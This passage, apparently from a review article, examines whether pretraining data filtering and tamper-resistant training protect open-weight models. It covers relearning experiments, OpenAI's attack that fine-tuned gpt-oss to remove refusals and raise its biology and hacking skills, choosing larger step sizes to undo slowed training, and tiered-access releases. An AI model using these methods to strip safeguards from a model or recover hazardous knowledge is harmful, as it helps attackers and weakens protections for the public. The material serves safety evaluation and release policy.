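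The held-out questions give weaker support for that conclusion, because the filtered model still trailed by 6.0 percentage points, down from 14.7. With only 100 questions, luck in their selection could shift a score by about five points, so the test cannot establish whether the remaining gap is real. The team also reasoned that a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each model, but they did not try to make the unfiltered model learn faster. Doing so might widen the gap again.

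It is also unclear how much biology the filtered model learned. The test used the full benchmark, including the 405 guessable questions. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 35% on the other 868 and the unfiltered model 43%. If fine-tuning had taught both models to answer every guessable question and nothing else, they would have scored about 55% and 61% on the whole benchmark. The observed scores were close to this, at 54.0% and 60.0%. The match may be a coincidence, since the 100 held-out questions may contain a different share of guessable ones, but the filtered model could have improved this much without learning any virology.

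The slowed model's result is also hard to interpret because its final score on the 100 held-out questions, 42.7%, was ten points below the unfiltered model's score on the full benchmark before any fine-tuning. Either those questions were harder than average or the training harmed the model, and in both cases the score is a poor measure of recovered knowledge.

The two teams also used very different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues ran 34 times as many updates and trained on scientific papers instead of exam questions. Their other attack was fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles that lack facts about viruses, so rearranging the weights would hardly help it.

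The claim that the original resistance was an artifact therefore goes beyond the evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and this budget, and accept that filtering can slow an attack. Their test still gives good reason to doubt that 10,000 steps measures how long the filtered models could resist attack, because O'Brien's team did not try the attack on rearranged versions of the same models. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026, but they had already acknowledged that other attacks would probably recover more.

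### What a guarantee would have to bound

A guarantee of slow relearning has to limit how far each update can move the model's answers. For a model with a single output z, the relevant quantity is

K = Σ (∂z/∂w)²

where the sum runs over all the weights w. One update of step size η changes the output by approximately −ηK(∂L/∂z). In the two-weight model, K is a² + b², which is 1 at (0, 1), 0.01 at (0, 0.1) and 0 at (0, 0), so it accounts for the different speeds where mutual information does not.

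A small K at release does not guarantee slow relearning, because training changes K. Starting from (0, 0.1), for example, K doubles in the first step. Rosati and colleagues point out that a guarantee would have to control both K and the approximation error along every path an attack might take.

A guarantee of slow relearning would also have to limit the step size, as one of their experiments shows. They attached a small trainable part to a frozen language model and made 14 versions, all with identical outputs that contained no information about the task. The fastest version typically reached 70% accuracy after one update. A version with its internal signals scaled down to a fiftieth needed 306 updates, and versions scaled down further did not reach 70% within 500. But for any version with a signal above zero, a proportionately larger step size reproduces the fastest version's training exactly.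 Anyone who has the weights can choose the step size, so this kind of slowness offers little protection.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers found a similar limit. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed SpecDef, which alters the structure of the weights to slow later training. They prove that it works when nobody is trying to defeat it, but also that an attacker who knows enough about this kind of defence can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size. DETER may face the same problem if it works by rearranging the weights rather than by removing more knowledge.

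Mutual information can still guarantee something about the data an attacker needs. If θ is the released weights, D the fine-tuning data, θ′ the weights after fine-tuning and Y a set of facts, then

I(Y; θ′) ≤ I(Y; θ) + I(Y; D | θ)

as long as the attacker has no other source of information about Y. When the first term on the right is zero, everything the fine-tuned model knows about those facts must come from the fine-tuning data, however the attacker arranges the weights and whatever the step size. The split-facts test relies on the same reasoning. An attacker in position 4, who has no text on the subject, therefore cannot recover facts that the weights neither contain nor allow anyone to infer.

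An attacker in position 5 has the text, and the inequality sets no minimum on the time needed to learn from it. A guarantee against that attacker would need a lower bound on computation that holds for every training method, step size and rearrangement of the weights within the attacker's resources. None of the filtering or unlearning methods tested so far has such a bound.

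## What developers of open-weight and hosted models do

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot prove that the safeguards will last, so the decision to release depends partly on an estimate of what an altered copy could do. OpenAI has described in detail its estimate for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters that it released in August 2025 along with a 21-billion-parameter version. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

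### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two safeguards built into the model. The company used filters it had developed for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining text. It later trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills, data on the hazardous subject and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They assumed this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. That assumption probably depends more on expertise than on money, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $6 million at a rental price of $3 an hour.

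The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. With further training, the team tried to make the model better at biology, where it could use a web browser, and at breaking into computer systems.

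OpenAI tested whether an altered version of gpt-oss reached the level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below High. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the company's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it for that task.

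SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested the altered model. Wallace and colleagues report that it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model from China. The model card, however, places it below o3 in reliability and depth. SecureBio's full assessment also included design tasks and manual probing, which may explain the difference.

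Fine-tuning helped much less with computer intrusion. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing contributed useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. No model completed a scenario unaided in simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps.

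OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company also asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI systems, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent, and added a test of laboratory troubleshooting based on procedures not available online.

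This test was much more demanding than measuring how often the released model refuses, but it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the training dataset was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and the tools were basic. The researchers expect that better software around the model could improve its results.

### What filtering contributed to gpt-oss

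Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Filtering training data does little to counter either change, because a model that no longer refuses can use hazardous text it finds online. A developer who tests a filtered model only without a browser may underestimate its hazardous capabilities.

Another comparison in the study seems to count against filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related pretraining datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability. The researchers removed o4-mini's refusals too and expected it to do better than gpt-oss in biology, but they found no clear advantage.

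Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. Important facts usually appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of the documents may still learn most of the facts. The two models also differed in other ways, any of which could have hidden a small effect. The result does suggest that a developer gains little by merely reducing the amount of biology text.

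Wallace and colleagues interpret the same result more hopefully. Because halving the biology data made so little difference, they reason, an attacker might not gain much by adding more. But they did not test this by training the model on the documents the filters had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so could improve the model further. Such training could supply missing facts, whereas reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use what it knows or can look up.

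This leaves a gap in the evidence for the release. O'Brien and colleagues attacked small filtered models with a large corpus on the subject. OpenAI tested a far more capable model against an attacker with a much larger budget, but that attacker did not have the removed corpus. A developer that has filtered its own data already has most of what it needs to combine the two tests.

### Inkling and Muse Glimmer

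In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks, and remained comparable to existing open models.

The attack that Thinking Machines describes only removed refusals, while OpenAI also trained its model to become better at hazardous subjects. Thinking Machines also had four outside organizations test Inkling, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cybersecurity. The testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models.

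Thinking Machines regards data filtering as promising but unproven. It hypothesizes that some dangerous biology consists of specific findings that a model learns from specific documents, so a developer could withhold those documents without much harm to ordinary use. A capable model might still work out the findings through general reasoning. The company presents filtering as a research question, not as a safeguard it has built into Inkling.

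Outsiders can learn little about Inkling's training data. In *Inkling* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison writes that the model card is much shorter than he has come to expect from American laboratories and that he found almost nothing of interest in the data documentation. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the last training phase used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Such data can reintroduce a subject that a developer has filtered from its web text, so developers who rely on filtering have to check the generated data too.

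Meta's recent releases raise a similar question. Meta says the protections in Muse Spark, a hosted model, begin with filtering its training data. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the decision to deploy the model. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes. During pretraining, the smaller model learned to reproduce Muse Spark's outputs.

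Distillation of this kind could carry the benefit of filtering from a hosted model to an open one. If Muse Spark never learned a hazardous fact, its outputs cannot teach that fact to Muse Glimmer. The smaller model could still learn it from later training, which also included text that Muse Spark had not generated. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that Meta assessed Muse Glimmer for open-weight release in all the relevant risk categories. NVIDIA, which offers the model to its own customers, lists the amount of training text and its collection method as undisclosed.

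### What other developers disclose

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organization. The table shows how much the developers wrote about selecting training data for safety and about testing altered versions of their models.

| Model | Developer | Data selection for safety | Tampering tests |
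|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |
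| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

The survey does not assess how well any of these measures worked, and a developer may have taken precautions without reporting them. The six that mention data selection did not necessarily filter their pretraining text, because some of the passages are about data for later training. None of the ten mentions training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The list includes no model from the French developer Mistral.

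At the time, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Inkling is now a second. Z.AI has also changed its practice since GLM-4.5. With GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

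Short documentation makes it hard to learn from these releases. If a filtered model still knows a hazardous subject, the cause could be a limit of filtering itself or a weak filter. Outsiders cannot tell which unless the developer reports how much text it removed and how it chose that text. Casper and colleagues point out that model cards often omit this information, and that private developers currently have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open models.

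### Evo 2 and the missing viral genomes

Developers of biological models have also used filtering. Evo 2, an open-weight model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. The released model was poor at predicting these genomes, as they intended.

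Later fine-tuning restored some of the excluded knowledge about viruses. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that a version fine-tuned on human viruses also became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. On one task relevant to misuse, its predictions were only somewhat better than chance. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that the released model already contained some useful information about viruses.

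These results show that filtering is less durable when the missing data are easy to obtain, and public databases contain many viral genomes. Viruses also share much of their biology with the organisms they infect, so a sequence model can learn something about viruses from the genomes that remain. The results do not show that anyone could use Evo 2 to design a working virus.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

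Hosted models can benefit from filtering too. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which offers its Claude models only through hosted access. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch. For each pair, they trained one model on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool to keep the number of training examples equal.

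The researchers tried several kinds of classifier, from simple lists of names to large language models. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on text that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but would have cost too much to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.94.

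They therefore used the small classifier on the full corpus and tried adding the large one as a second check. The combination did not reduce the model's hazardous knowledge and slightly raised its score, probably because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the classifier test. High accuracy on generated examples may therefore not show that a filter works, and a developer may have to train a model to find out.

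At the chosen threshold, the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of above-chance performance that filtering removed:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The 2.9-point drop is several times the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points per score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant decline. Results in mathematics were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others.

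It is less clear how much the reduction matters in practice. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had shown little hazardous knowledge to begin with, and filtering removed only a third of that margin. By the same calculation, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 46% of the above-chance score on their biology questions, though their filter, models and test all differed. Clues in the wording of the questions may have affected both figures.

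Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the filtered model, leaving its resistance to fine-tuning for later work. Their experiment therefore supports filtering as a way to reduce hazardous knowledge in a hosted model, but provides no evidence about what would happen if someone obtained the model's weights.

### Different safeguards for different users

In 2026, hosted providers have tried to limit who can use dangerous capabilities instead of removing them for everyone. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, so they could prepare their defences. It now offers one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for different users. OpenAI similarly limits access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

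This arrangement suits capabilities that defenders need. A security team must find a flaw before repairing it, so a model that cannot find flaws is of little use to them. The provider can start with a few vetted users, watch how they use the model, and later widen or withdraw access. Thinking Machines regards hosted fine-tuning as another step between ordinary hosted access and open weights, because users can adapt the model while the provider still monitors them.

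None of these controls would restrict someone who stole the weights, because the controls would stay on the provider's servers. Refusal training would carry over because it alters the weights, but the gpt-oss experiment shows that a skilled team can undo it with little loss of ability. When two products run on the same weights, stealing the more restricted product's copy is as damaging as stealing the other's.

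Removing the knowledge from those weights would protect against a thief, but would also deny it to vetted users. For virology, keeping the knowledge in a separate module or database might protect it from theft while still letting vetted users access it, but hacking skill is harder to separate from general programming ability. Protecting the weights is therefore essential to any system of tiered access for hosted models with strong cyber capabilities.

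### The short lag of open models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. Older estimates cited by Casper and colleagues ranged from six to twelve months. A short lag limits what any one developer can achieve by removing knowledge. If a hosted provider removes virology knowledge from its model, an attacker may need to wait only a few months for a similarly capable open model that has it.

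The same problem affects developers of open models, since an attacker can choose the least protected one. While OpenAI was evaluating gpt-oss, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison and found that they performed well enough on biosecurity tests that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. OpenAI had not fine-tuned either model, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them.

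OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their releases partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds to what is already available. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is free to download. Over many decisions it can mislead, because each developer may correctly find that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last while the whole series moves from harmless to very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

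Removal can still be worthwhile under these conditions, especially if the most capable open models all leave out the same knowledge. An attacker would then have to choose between a weaker model that includes the knowledge and a stronger one that has to be taught it. A single unfiltered open frontier model would remove much of that benefit. The value of filtering therefore depends on what competitors release, which a developer cannot know when it prepares its pretraining data months earlier.

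A four-month lag in general ability also doesn't imply the same lag in every hazardous capability. An open model may match a closed one at mathematics but contain less knowledge about a particular pathogen. Even a short delay gives hosted providers and defenders some time to repair software or improve screening, if defenders get access early enough.

### The case for open release

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open release, besides its benefits for privacy, adaptation and outside testing, lowers barriers to competition and gives more countries and institutions a say in how AI develops. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which publishes open models and so has an interest in the question.

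Thinking Machines argues that people who do a job often know best what an AI system should do in it, and that open weights let them change the system directly. It also argues that if only a few companies can train and alter strong models, everyone else becomes less able to understand or govern those models.

Open weights also help defenders. The winning team in a cybersecurity competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI used gpt-oss as the basis for classifiers that check text against a safety policy. Researchers found many of the weaknesses of refusal training and unlearning because they could examine and alter open models, so restricting access would also slow the search for better safeguards.

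These benefits do not require every open model to contain hazardous knowledge. A hospital that wants a private model for medical notes loses little if the developer has removed details of dangerous pathogens. Vaccine researchers may lose more, although they could fine-tune the model on their own papers. An attacker with the same papers could do the same, so a developer cannot make this kind of misuse harder without also making some legitimate work harder.

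### Recommendations for release

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers require adversarial fine-tuning tests before open release. The tests should measure the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced attacker could extract. Developers should also set stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones.

The framework divides models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a model in the green zone if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone alters the model. In the yellow zone, they should restrict access or release the model in stages. A model in the red zone crosses a defined limit for unacceptable harm, and the developer should suspend its release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed.

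Tse and colleagues point out that once a model's weights circulate freely, a skilled team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for people without technical skills to download. A safeguard that would stop most individual users can therefore still fail if one capable group does the work of removing it and shares the altered copy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tamper-resistant training as promising but difficult to make robust. It warns that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, but acknowledges that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. According to Tse and colleagues, the report suggests giving auditors full access before release and widening access gradually, so that they can find flaws while the developer can still act on them.

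Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable open models should evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Someone who substantially changes such a model can take on a provider's responsibilities. It is still unsettled who is responsible when an anonymous user alters a model and causes harm.

The framework calls data filtering one of the most durable defences and recommends combining it with others. It cites three studies for the claim that filtered models resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models treated after training. Only O'Brien and colleagues' study clearly supports this. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and Maini and colleagues filtered out toxic and harmful content, which did not make their models consistently more resistant.
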